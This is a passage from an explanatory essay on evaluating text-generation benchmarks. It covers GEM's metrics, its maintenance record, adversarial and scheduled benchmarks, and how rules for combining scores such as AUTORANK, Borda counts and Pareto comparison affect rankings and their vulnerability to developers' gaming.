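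The six-to-one split against T5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six metrics compare the outputs with the same references, and five of them do so by counting matches. If T5 chose different words from the reference writers, all six scores would fall for the same reason. T5's BLEURT score could reflect the shared meaning, but it might also reflect a style that BLEURT scores highly for reasons unrelated to quality. Length does not explain the disagreement, because the systems' outputs all average between 22 and 23 words. The diversity metrics show that T5 repeats itself most, with only 7 words occurring just once in its entire output, compared with 16 to 19 for the others. Only human ratings could settle which ranking is better, and the baseline results include none. GEM's display shows the disagreement, but a developer who prefers T5 can still quote only its BLEURT score.

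In other cases, a problem shows up in a simple metric but not in a more sophisticated one. On DART, another dataset of structured facts, T5 has a BERTScore of 0.901, close to its 0.914 on ToTTo. But its ROUGE-2 score is 0.0 on DART, compared with 48.3 on ToTTo. A zero means the outputs shared almost no two-word sequences with the references, which suggests a fault in the model or in the scoring.

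### Withheld metrics

The 2021 paper's most direct plan against gaming, described in one sentence, was to score the test submissions with additional, unnamed metrics to avoid overfitting to the known ones. A team that had tuned its system to BLEU and BLEURT would then find out whether the gains carried over to an unseen metric. This works only if the team cannot guess the metric and the metric has different weaknesses from the known ones. The organisers also intended to announce the test metrics, so each would have been secret for only one round.

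Publishing every system's outputs, which Schmidtová and colleagues also recommend, lets researchers score them again with metrics developed later. This provides a similar check without relying on secrecy, because no team can tune its system to a metric that does not exist yet. The new scores come too late to affect the original results, but they can show where those results were misleading.

### GEMv2

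The first version of GEM was hard to extend, and *GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) identifies three problems with it. The organisers managed all the data centrally, which made adding datasets too complicated. They also computed all metrics in one software framework, but different metrics needed conflicting versions of the same software, and contributors without powerful computers struggled to run them. Finally, the people who documented datasets needed more guidance.

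Researchers usually stick to old datasets and metrics so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. The new version follows from Gehrmann and colleagues' argument that the field should instead standardise how researchers add new datasets and metrics, and let the datasets and metrics themselves change.

To add a dataset, a contributor needs its authors' consent, a permissive licence, and a task with text as both input and output. The contributor then writes a loader, a short program that converts the data into a common format, so a developer can switch to a new dataset by changing one name in the code. Every example gets a text input, a target text, a list of references and a permanent identification number, which lets the software match outputs to inputs even if someone has shuffled them. The contributor also fills out a data card, which describes who made the dataset and how,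 how to evaluate systems on it, and its risks, such as containing personal information. An online form explains each question and shows how much of the card is still missing.

Adding a metric takes a similar amount of work. The contributor writes a function that takes outputs and references and returns scores, and GEM's metric library handles the rest, including splitting texts into words and storing earlier results. If the metric needs unusual software, the contributor can put it in a container, a package that isolates it from other software. The library can then score outputs on any of more than 100 data splits with a single command. Everyone who uses the library runs the same implementation of each metric, which helps with the problem of incompatible BLEU scores.

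GEMv2 has 40 datasets in 51 languages, up from 18 languages and, by its own count, 13 datasets in the first version. Contributors wrote the loaders and data cards during a month-long hackathon. Seventeen of the datasets have challenge sets. English still dominates, with 28 datasets. French is next, with 8, and 33 of the languages appear in only one dataset each. By April 2024, Hugging Face's *GEM benchmark* page listed 43 datasets, but its submission form no longer worked.

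The new selection process also gave up some control over quality. In 2021, members voted on which datasets to include, but in 2022 the organisers deliberately did not judge quality and applied only the three requirements. This let the benchmark grow faster, but users have to recognise a poor dataset from its data card.

GEM's openness also makes gaming easier. Developers can run its metrics on their own computers as often as they like before submitting. They choose which datasets and metrics to report, although anyone with the outputs can compute the other scores.

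### What the shared tasks produced

GEM's organisers ran their first shared task, a competition on common data, alongside a workshop in August 2021. According to the workshop's ACL proceedings, the organisers announced preliminary results there, and volunteers helped with the evaluations. The proceedings contain four reports by participants but no paper with the overall results. There appears to be no public record that the organisers ever scored submissions with the withheld metrics, so we cannot judge from this plan whether withholding metrics works.

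There was also little to compare across participants, because GEM did not require teams to cover every dataset. One of the four reports is about simplification, and another is about CommonGen, where a system must write a sentence that includes a given set of concepts. In *Structure-to-Text Generation with Self-Training, Acceptability Classifiers and Context-Conditioning*, Bakshi, Batra and colleagues (2021) used three datasets: E2E, the English part of WebNLG, and the dialogue data. They had a model generate additional training examples, then filtered these with a classifier for acceptable text and a check on whether the input could be reconstructed from the output. This made the texts more accurate but helped little when the model already had the full training data.

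A later shared task, in 2024, is much better documented. Teams had to register to receive the test data, and GEM promised early registrants priority in the human evaluation (*Shared Task*, 2024). *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the English and Spanish results for turning small sets of facts into text. Half of the inputs came from the same source as WebNLG, and half were newly collected from Wikidata, a public database. Each set of facts had three versions. The factual version might give Barack Obama's year of birth as 1961, the counterfactual version would give that year for Lady Gaga, and the fictional version would give an invented year for an invented person. A system that relies on facts memorized in training instead of the input should do worse on the last two.

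At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four questions: whether it contains all the information, contains only that information, is grammatical, and is fluent. The English texts alone received 62,756 human ratings. Four LLM judges, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, rated the same texts using the same instructions. The table shows average ratings on two of the questions for the six systems that covered all the English data.

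| System | Method | Nothing left out: people | Nothing left out: LLM judges | Fluency: people | Fluency: LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and a large language model | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.98 | 6.95 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and a large language model | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.78 | 6.87 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 6.78 | 4.60 | 5.85 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Large language model | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.75 | 6.93 |
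| OSU-CompLing | Large language model | 4.73 | 6.19 | 5.23 | 6.82 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and a small paraphrasing model | 4.47 | 5.46 | 5.07 | 6.61 |

RDFpyrealb and DCU-NLG-Small both use hand-written grammars, but DCU-NLG-Small then paraphrases the text to make it more natural. It scores 0.47 points higher than RDFpyrealb for fluency and 1.10 points lower for completeness. The two grammars also differ, so these gaps may not come from paraphrasing alone. Still, a benchmark that measured only fluency would rank DCU-NLG-Small higher even though it leaves out more facts, which supports GEM's decision to report several qualities separately.

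The LLM judges mostly ranked the systems as people did, but they gave scores so close to the maximum that good systems were harder to tell apart. They also rated RDFpyrealb's accuracy higher than people did. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that clumsy sentences may have lowered people's ratings of accuracy, even though the question was only about content. If so, one quality of a text can also distort human ratings of another.

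The counterfactual inputs exposed a weakness in the five systems that use neural models. On whether a text contains only the given information, people scored these systems 0.28 to 0.57 points lower for counterfactual inputs than for factual ones. The score of RDFpyrealb, which has no stored knowledge of the real world, fell by only 0.08. The new Wikidata inputs were less of a challenge. The two systems that depend mainly on hand-written rules did worse on them, but the others had similar or better scores. Sedoc and colleagues point out that language models have probably been trained on the Wikipedia texts that contain the same facts, so facts that are new to a benchmark may already be in a model's training data.

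GEM's lexical and semantic metrics reward a system for resembling human-written references, but people rated such references below the output of most systems. For the factual inputs from the older source, they also rated 180 texts that human writers had produced for WebNLG. These scored 5.41 for fluency, lower than six of the seven participating systems, and 5.14 for completeness, lower than five. In earlier competitions on this data, human texts had come first or close to it. The writers had worked under constraints that may have made their texts less natural, and some of the differences are not statistically significant. But once systems write better than the reference writers, a system can lose points by improving, and adding more metrics that use the same references does not fix this.

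Sedoc and colleagues are deliberately delaying the release of half of the human ratings. The 2021 plan withheld metrics instead, but the delay could serve a related purpose. Researchers could use the hidden ratings to test new metrics that developers had no chance to tune to them. But human evaluation on this scale is slow. The English and Spanish results appeared in autumn 2025, about a year after the competition, and the raters had still not finished the Swahili texts.

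## How is a living benchmark kept up, and does the upkeep last?

A living benchmark needs people to keep working on it after the first paper is published. Test items leak into training data or become too easy, better datasets appear, metrics become inadequate for newer systems, and researchers find better ways to collect human ratings. The test items, datasets, metrics and rating methods take different amounts of work to update, and every update makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

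### What can be renewed

Test items are easiest to renew when somebody else has already written both the inputs and the references. Gehrmann and colleagues built GEM's Covid-19 challenge sets by rerunning the scripts that had collected the original news datasets, and newspapers supplied both the articles and the summaries. Questions written specially for a benchmark take more work, because someone has to write each one and someone else should check it. In both cases, the organisers have to run the older systems again, because a score on the old items cannot replace a score on the new ones. GEM's organisers kept this manageable by choosing small baseline systems, almost all of which anyone could reproduce within two to three hours in an online notebook. Organisers cannot rerun a commercial model once its owner has withdrawn it.

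Replacing a whole dataset also changes any average that includes it. Suppose a system averages 70 points over ten datasets, and the organisers replace two where it scored 90 with two harder ones where it scores 50. Its average falls to 62, although the system is the same. Its average over the eight datasets that remain is 65 in both versions, so that average still allows a fair comparison between them. This is why GEM's organisers planned to replace only a few datasets at a time.

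GEM has no overall score, so its results are compared one dataset at a time, which works only if the datasets stay the same. For GEMv2, Gehrmann and colleagues re-split WikiLingua so that systems could work from and into any of its 18 languages, instead of only into English. They changed 23 of the 40 datasets through filtering, new splits or new configurations, so a score on GEM's version of a dataset may not be comparable with a score on the original.

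Metrics are easier to replace because researchers can apply a new one to old outputs. The metric's developer does most of the work, and the organisers pay only for computing. By May 2024, GEM offered millions of stored outputs from more than 20 models for this purpose. The method fails when researchers can no longer run a metric in its original form, a particular risk with LLM judges that only a company can host.

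Human-rating protocols are the most expensive part to renew. No formula converts fluency ratings from 1 to 7 into a list of marked errors, so organisers who change the protocol need people to rate some of the old outputs again. In 2021, GEM's organisers planned to write separate guidelines for summaries, dialogue, simplification and descriptions of data. They also planned to ask every participating team to rate some outputs, which would give them a standard for checking paid crowd workers' ratings. WMT had relied on its participants in this way for years.

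### GEM's promises and its record

In 2021, GEM's organisers committed to regular updates and described how they would make them. The table compares their main promises with what happened.

| Promise in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Choose datasets every year, in a process similar to the first vote | One large expansion in 2022, through an open call without a vote |
| Replace a small number of datasets at a time | The organisers kept all 13 existing datasets and added 27 |
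| Update the published results automatically | GEMv2 introduced automatic scoring in 2022, but the submission form had stopped working by April 2024 |
| Keep expanding the list of metrics | The metric library gained several metrics, mostly older ones |

GEMv2 added datasets without removing any, which kept old scores usable. But this also kept "solved" tasks, which the 2021 design was supposed to replace with harder ones.

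The growth also depended on a short burst of volunteer work. The first paper had 56 authors at 44 institutions, organised in groups for tasks such as summarisation and human evaluation. After the GEMv2 hackathon, the organisers took over maintenance. When Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed their documentation, they identified a need to make clear who would update it if a dataset changed or someone found a flaw.

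Few updates followed. In August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts the data, listed 44 GEM datasets, one more than in April 2024. Thirty-four had not changed since 2022, and the latest change to any was in October 2024. But people still use the data. The list showed about 8,000 recent downloads of WikiLingua and 3,000 of XLSum, a collection of news summaries in many languages.

The automatic scoring system was more fragile than the data because it had to keep working with other software. A developer uploaded a system's outputs through an online form, which started a job on Hugging Face's AutoTrain service to compute the metrics and send the scores to GEM's website. The change history of GEM's *submission-form* shows that one Hugging Face employee wrote the main program and had to adapt it in December 2021 and June 2022 as the company's service changed. The June 2022 change was the last, and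 in 2025, almost three years later, the form displayed a runtime error. A change in an outside service after June 2022 may have broken it, though no public explanation exists.

The results page stayed online longer than the form and was still running in spring 2024, when the files behind GEM's results were about two years old. Visitors could see old scores but not add new ones through the form, and nothing on a page like this shows that the comparison has stopped. According to NetAtlas, a web directory, GEM's home page still said in February 2026, "We will regularly update GEM".

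Developers can still run the metric library on their own computers. Its additions include chrF, MoverScore and Prism, all from 2020 or earlier. The four trained metrics named in GEM's installation instructions, such as BLEURT, were already part of the 2021 selection. The trained metrics need about 3 GB, compared with 300 MB for the basic installation, so the library skips them unless the user requests them. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore loses most of the protection that GEM's variety of metrics was meant to provide.

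GEM's workshops did much better than its benchmark. The ACL Anthology's page *Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics (GEM)* lists five sets of proceedings:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 |
| 2022 | 46 |
| 2023 | 33 |
| 2025 | 68 |
| 2026 | 77 |

GEM has no volume for 2024, when the organisers ran their shared task at a conference in Tokyo instead. For the 2025 workshop, GEM's *First call for papers* announced a dataset of one billion model predictions, with prompts and references, for research on evaluation. ACL's *The fourth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop* reports that the workshop also hosted ReproNLP, a shared task in which teams repeat earlier evaluations to see whether they get the same results.

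By 2026 the workshop had its own website, separate from the benchmark's. Schmidtova's (2025) announcement in *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop (GEM)* names Gehrmann as one of eight chairs, so the people behind the benchmark had not all left, but the workshop's subject had widened. ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop* invites papers on evaluating language models in general, and its example of a living benchmark is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' replies. GEM survives as a research community and a data archive, but there is little sign since 2022 of the yearly renewal that made it a living benchmark. Academic rewards may be part of the reason, since researchers get credit for workshop papers but seldom for repairing a web form.

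### Adversarial and scheduled questions

GEM relied on its members to decide when a dataset needed replacing. Dynabench, an online platform, instead collects new items by having people look for a model's mistakes. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Dynabench* because models were quickly reaching excellent benchmark scores while still failing on simple examples. An annotator sees a model's answers in a web browser and tries to write an example that the model will misclassify but another person will not, since an example that confuses everyone is little help in judging the model. Developers can then train a better model on the collected examples, and annotators can look for mistakes in that one.

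Adversarial collection makes scores hard to compare. If a test set contains only examples that fooled model A, then model A scores zero on it by construction. Model B may get half of them right because it makes different mistakes, even if it is no better overall. A fair comparison requires examples collected against several models, or an ordinary test set alongside the adversarial one.

Dynabench began with four language tasks and needed paid or volunteer annotators as well as engineers to host the models. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced the engineering work by generating the web pages and model-hosting infrastructure from a short configuration file written by the owner of a new task. Facebook's AI research laboratory launched Dynabench but later handed it over to MLCommons, an association that runs industry benchmarks, which formed a working group to develop it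 further. The old code page, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now directs contributors to MLCommons. Handing a benchmark to an organisation protects it from the departure of its founders, but does not provide money to pay annotators for new examples.

LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues launched in June 2024, is updated on a schedule instead. The team planned monthly updates that would replace the whole benchmark about every six months, and withheld the newest questions from publication. The questions come from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Software can check every answer, which removes the cost of human raters and the errors of LLM judges. The team labels each release with its date so that readers compare only scores from the same release.

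Even this largely automated schedule slipped. LiveBench's first three releases came in June, July and August 2024, the fourth in November, and the fifth in April 2025. Its method is also of limited use for text generation. LiveBench asks models to summarise news articles, but it checks whether the summaries follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit, not whether they are good.

### How long adversarial collection can help

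A process like Dynabench's might stop producing better models even with unlimited money for annotators. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* for classifiers that choose between two labels. They made the generous assumptions that a perfect classifier exists, that annotators can find all the kinds of cases the current model gets wrong, and that developers can always train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.

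Developers first train a model h₀ on ordinary data, and annotators collect its errors. The developers then train h₁ on equal parts ordinary data and errors of h₀, and h₂ on equal parts ordinary data, errors of h₀ and errors of h₁. The three models decide each case by majority vote.

When the ordinary data represent all the cases of interest, this works because two models are rarely wrong on the same case. The first model, h₀, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. Those cases make up half of the second dataset, so h₁ can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of them without exceeding its own limit of ε. Both models are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for h₀ and h₂, and 6ε² for h₁ and h₂. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, three rounds reduce the guaranteed error rate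 from 1% to 0.11%.

Further rounds may add little because each batch of old errors becomes a smaller share of the data. With 100 equal batches and an allowed error rate ε of 1%, a model can stay within its limit while getting one entire batch wrong, so it may repeat mistakes that an earlier round had corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that, if the family of classifiers is flexible enough, then for three or more rounds and any weighting of the batches, there are cases in which the vote's error rate is at least ε²/8. The guarantee after three rounds is also proportional to ε², so more rounds can improve it by a constant factor at most.

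This is a worst-case result, and a lucky sequence of models could still reach zero errors. To see how often progress stalls, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50 times on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that a first model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to each new model's errors. On both datasets, the vote's average error rate levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that did badly early on continued to do badly. But the simulation reweighted existing examples, and human annotators might find kinds of error that no fixed dataset contains.

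Wrong or disputed labels make matters worse. Suppose 2% of cases have random labels, and a model's errors on the other cases amount to only 0.1% of all cases. The model will also miss about half of the randomly labelled cases, or 1% of all cases, so about ten of every eleven errors that annotators collect will be noise. No later model can learn to predict random labels, so annotators will keep collecting these cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than ε, such cases can make up a substantial part of the dataset for many rounds, making the benchmark less and less representative of the real task.

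A more complicated design reduces the error rate further, to the order of ε³, but requires nine rounds of collection. The organisers run the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the previous combined models to the starting data, and then take a vote among the three results. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for ε⁴ but proved that the design cannot guarantee it. They also note that no known study of dynamic benchmarks had gone beyond 20 rounds, so adding more layers would soon become impractical.

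Shirali and colleagues cite GEM as a dynamic benchmark, but their theory applies to it only loosely. GEM's members chose datasets for their variety and never built them from a model's errors. The proofs also assume that each input has one correct label, but a document has no single correct summary. The warning about noise probably applies even more to text generation, because people disagree more about the quality of a text than about the label of a photograph.

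### Letting metrics compete

New questions do not help if the metric that scores the answers is out of date. To solve this, Jungo Kasai and colleagues proposed the bidimensional leaderboard, or Billboard, in 2022. It accepts both outputs from text generation systems and new metrics. Each metric scores the outputs of all the systems, and the leaderboard ranks metrics by how well their scores match human judgements. It then combines a few of the metrics into one score and ranks the systems by it. When someone submits a better metric, the leaderboard can score every stored output again, so old and new systems remain comparable.

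Kasai and colleagues built four Billboards covering translation, summarisation and image captioning. Combining a few metrics sometimes matched human judgements much better than any single metric did. Most metrics, especially those that use references, overrated machine-written texts compared with human-written ones. They concluded that metrics need updating as systems improve.

This design gives metric developers a reason to update the benchmark themselves, which GEM's open invitation to contribute did not. Upkeep is still limited by the supply of human judgements, because a Billboard can only show which metric is best for the systems that people have rated, and a metric that ranked those systems well may fail on newer ones. Someone therefore has to keep paying for new ratings, or the ranking of metrics becomes outdated along with the systems.

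### When upkeep ends

A popular benchmark with a company behind it can also close. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, ran openly available language models on a fixed set of public tests. In June 2024 the company replaced all the tests with harder ones and started a new ranking, so scores from the two versions were not comparable. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 13,000 models. The team said that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to pursue irrelevant improvements.

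Closing a leaderboard openly has an advantage over letting it go out of date, because readers learn that it is no longer kept current. Hugging Face told developers to stop relying on its ranking, and HELM's maintainers announced in 2026 that they would add no new evaluations. GEM's results page had no such notice in its record of changes, so a reader could easily have mistaken its old baselines for the current state of the field.

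Benchmarks also depend on platforms that their organisers do not control. CodaLab, a website that hosted research competitions, stopped accepting new ones in September 2025. It stopped processing submissions to existing competitions on January 20, 2026 (Letournel, 2026, *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*). Organisers can transfer a competition to CodaLab's successor, Codabench, which accepts the same files. But they have to do this themselves, so a competition that nobody maintains can no longer score new systems.

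## How are many scores combined into one ranking?

GEM publishes its scores side by side and leaves readers to weigh them. Competition organisers have to name a winner, so they need an aggregation rule, a formula that combines scores on several metrics or datasets into one score or ranking.

Such a formula F(m₁, …, m_k) is itself a metric, because it gives each text a number just as m₁ to m_k do. A developer who knows F can rerank candidates by it, filter training data with it or use it as a reward, as with BLEU. The formula also shows how much of one metric is worth giving up for another. If F = m₁/4 + m₂/10, one point on m₁ is worth 2.5 points on m₂, so a stylistic trick that raises m₁ by one point and lowers m₂ by two raises the total, whether or not readers like it. Combining metrics makes gaming harder only if tricks that raise F are rarer, or more likely to improve the text, than tricks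 that raise a single metric. That depends partly on the rule used to combine them, because different rules reward different tricks.

### Plain and standardised means

The plain mean averages a system's scores across all metrics. It is easy to understand, and a system's score does not depend on which other systems are compared. But the metric with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the ranking. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, add that some metrics have no upper limit, and that putting scores on a common scale would still not reflect how hard it is to improve on each task.

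A developer can exploit a plain mean by working only on the tasks where points are easiest to gain. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) work out the best strategy for a developer who trains on test items. The developer starts with the task where training would add the most points and works down until the total gain covers the gap to the leader. Suppose a model averages 60 over ten tasks and the leader averages 70, so the model needs 100 more points in total. If it scores 40 and 50 on two of the tasks and can reach 100 on both by memorising the answers, it gains 110 points from those two tasks alone.

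A standardised mean puts the metrics on a common scale before averaging them, usually by subtracting each metric's average over all systems and dividing by its standard deviation. Units no longer matter, but how much a point on each metric adds to the combined score depends on which systems are included.

### The AUTORANK formula

The WMT translation competition uses a variant of the standardised mean called AUTORANK. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe the 2025 version, which combined five metrics for most language pairs. Two were LLM judges, based on GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The others were MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. If x is a system's average score on a metric, its scaled score is

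z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile),

where the median, best score and percentile are taken over all systems for that language pair. The organisers average z over the metrics with equal weights. They then rescale the averages linearly so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

Subtracting the median shifts every system equally, so only the divisors affect the order. The formula also limits how much a developer can gain from one metric. The median is never below the 25th percentile, so the best z on any metric is at most 1. With five metrics, even an extremely high score on one of them puts a system at most 0.2 ahead of a system with the median score on that metric, but a very low score can put it behind by any amount. AUTORANK therefore gives developers a reason to raise several metrics together.

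The divisors can change the winner even when no translation changes. In this example, four systems compete on two metrics, and then two weak systems join them.

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average z, four systems | Average z, six systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| B | 88 | 74 | 0.475 | 0.563 |
| C and D | 86 | 64 | −0.275 | 0 |
| Two weak entrants | 70 | 64 | – | −0.5 |

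With four systems, the divisors are 90 − 86 = 4 and 74 − 64 = 10. A's two-point lead on metric 1 counts for 2/4 = 0.5, and B's four-point lead on metric 2 counts for 4/10 = 0.4, so A wins. The weak entrants lower the 25th percentile on metric 1 from 86 to 74, which raises the divisor to 16. A's lead now counts for only 2/16 = 0.125, while B's still counts for 0.4, so B wins.

A single weak entrant would not have changed the result, because the 25th percentile would have stayed at 86. If the scores had been divided by standard deviations instead, one weak entrant would have been enough to put B first. AUTORANK's percentiles protect against outliers, but only until these make up about a quarter of the field. A team could in principle enter weak systems to help its main one. The organisers can also affect the result without meaning to, since they added 24 of the 60 systems in 2025 themselves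 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

The table applies the formula to the 2025 scores for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. It compares Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised system with 7 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores of all 37 systems.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Divisor | Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in z |
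|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.80 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.168 | 0.72 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 28.4 | −0.33 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 21.3 | −0.15 |

Both LLM judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but AUTORANK placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first, at 1.0, and Gemini eighth, at 5.6. A plain mean of the same five scores would have put Gemini ahead, by 31.4 to 29.3, because only the judges score out of 100 and their larger numbers dominate the mean. AUTORANK weights the five scores equally, so the three learned metrics make up 60% of the total. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the scores of such metrics are often highly correlated, and if the three share an error, AUTORANK counts it three times. The judges can't be relied on to offset that error, since some participants had used the same judging method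 as a reward model.

The ranking determined which systems, typically 18 per language pair, received human ratings, and it was the final result for the rest. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters later placed it considerably lower. For 2026, WMT planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking and to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

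### Rank voting

Rank voting ignores the size of the scores. It ranks the systems on each metric or task, then combines the rankings as an election combines ballots. Colombo and colleagues start from the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. Because this can take too long to compute, they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks. When there are no ties, Borda gives the same order as the mean win rate, the share of a system's comparisons with other systems that it wins.

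In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks. Ranking by plain mean had an error above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, after only two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how clearly the systems differed. A two-stage Borda count, first over the test items in each task and then over tasks, reached that error only with 10 or 11 reversed tasks. The reversed tasks had score gaps at least as wide as those of the other tasks, which put the mean at a disadvantage.

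Gordienko and colleagues compared the rules on real leaderboards. For each model, they calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train it on to rank it first, assuming that training gives a perfect score on those tasks and changes no other scores. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 24 reasoning tasks. Pairwise majority places one model above another if it does at least as well on at least half the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks over all models.

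| Rule | MMLU: subjects needed | BBH: tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate does best because a perfect score on a task counts only as first place on that task, however far it is above the other scores. But the median describes a middling model, and a developer is more likely to cheat with a model that is already near the top. On BBH, training on five tasks or fewer would bring 0.98% of the 4,507 models to first place under the plain mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. These differences are much smaller than the medians suggest.

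Rank voting also gives developers a new reason to look for small gains on metrics where systems have similar scores. If ten systems have almost the same score on a metric, a tiny gain there can move a system up ten places, while a large gain on another metric may not move it up at all. A very bad score on a metric also does little extra harm, because last place counts the same however far behind the system is.

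### The worst score, or no combined score

A worst-case rule ranks each system by its lowest score. This rewards balance, and a trick that raises one metric at the expense of the others gains nothing unless that metric was the lowest. But a developer then needs to game only the lowest metric, and the rule doesn't protect against a weakness that all the metrics share. A faulty metric can also decide a system's rank. For example, T5's implausible ROUGE-2 score of 0.0 on one of GEM's datasets would have put it last. Developers can also use the rule as a training reward, which raises further problems.

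A Pareto comparison does not combine the scores, so, as with GEM's display, there is no total for a developer to raise. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Systems that no other system dominates are not ranked against each other.

A Pareto comparison rarely ranks one system above another when there are many metrics. If each of ten metrics favoured one of two systems at random, the chance that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Correlated metrics make dominance more likely, but a developer can still keep a system from being dominated by getting the highest score on a single metric. Periodic-400, the generator that lists common words, had the highest token entropy in its comparison, so no other system dominated it, and neither did human text.

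The rules disagree even on the small example with systems A and B:

| Rule | Winner among four systems | Winner after two weak systems join |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | B (81 to 80) | B |
| Standardised mean | A | B |
| AUTORANK | A | B |
| Rank voting | Tie between A and B | Tie between A and B |
| Worst score, unscaled | B (74 to 70) | B |
| Pareto comparison | Undecided between A and B | Undecided between A and B |

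Rank voting is stable here only because the newcomers score below both A and B on each metric. An entrant with 89 on metric 1 and 60 on metric 2 would push B to third place on metric 1, and A would win.

### Diversity against stability

No cleverer voting rule can completely remove this dependence on other entrants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has to give up at least one of several reasonable properties. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, and tasks that may rank the models in any order, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

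- If every task ranks model X above model Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always determines the result.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean win rate violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks. Here the original models are renamed P, Q and R, and the added model is S.

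| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q tie for first with ten pairwise wins each. P beats S on six tasks and Q beats S on all nine, so adding S puts Q ahead by 19 wins to 16. The order of P and Q has not changed on any task. Pairwise majority would ignore S when comparing P with Q, but it can produce a cycle. Here P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so no model is best.

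Both problems occur in practice when each metric is treated as a voter. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM's results on MMLU, which include accuracy, response time and output length. It found circular majorities in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others under a rule that averages ranks. On world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth when Llama 2 was added, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison.

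Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics often rank models in more orderly ways. If the models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric's ranking has one peak and falls steadily on both sides, pairwise majority always produces a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. Organisers can check for this condition before they choose a rule.

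Zhang and Hardt measured the instability of real benchmarks directly, because Arrow's theorem does not show how large it is and does not apply to rules that average scores. They defined diversity as the disagreement between the tasks' rankings, from 0 when all tasks agree to 1 when the rankings look random. To test seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but preserves their order. They then searched for the share of answers to replace in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

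More diverse benchmarks were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the change in the ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and noise could move one model across 86% of the ranking. For SuperGLUE, a set of similar language-understanding tasks, diversity was 0.13 and the largest move was 33%. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, for eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, which were tested by adding weaker models. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes would usually disrupt the rankings less.

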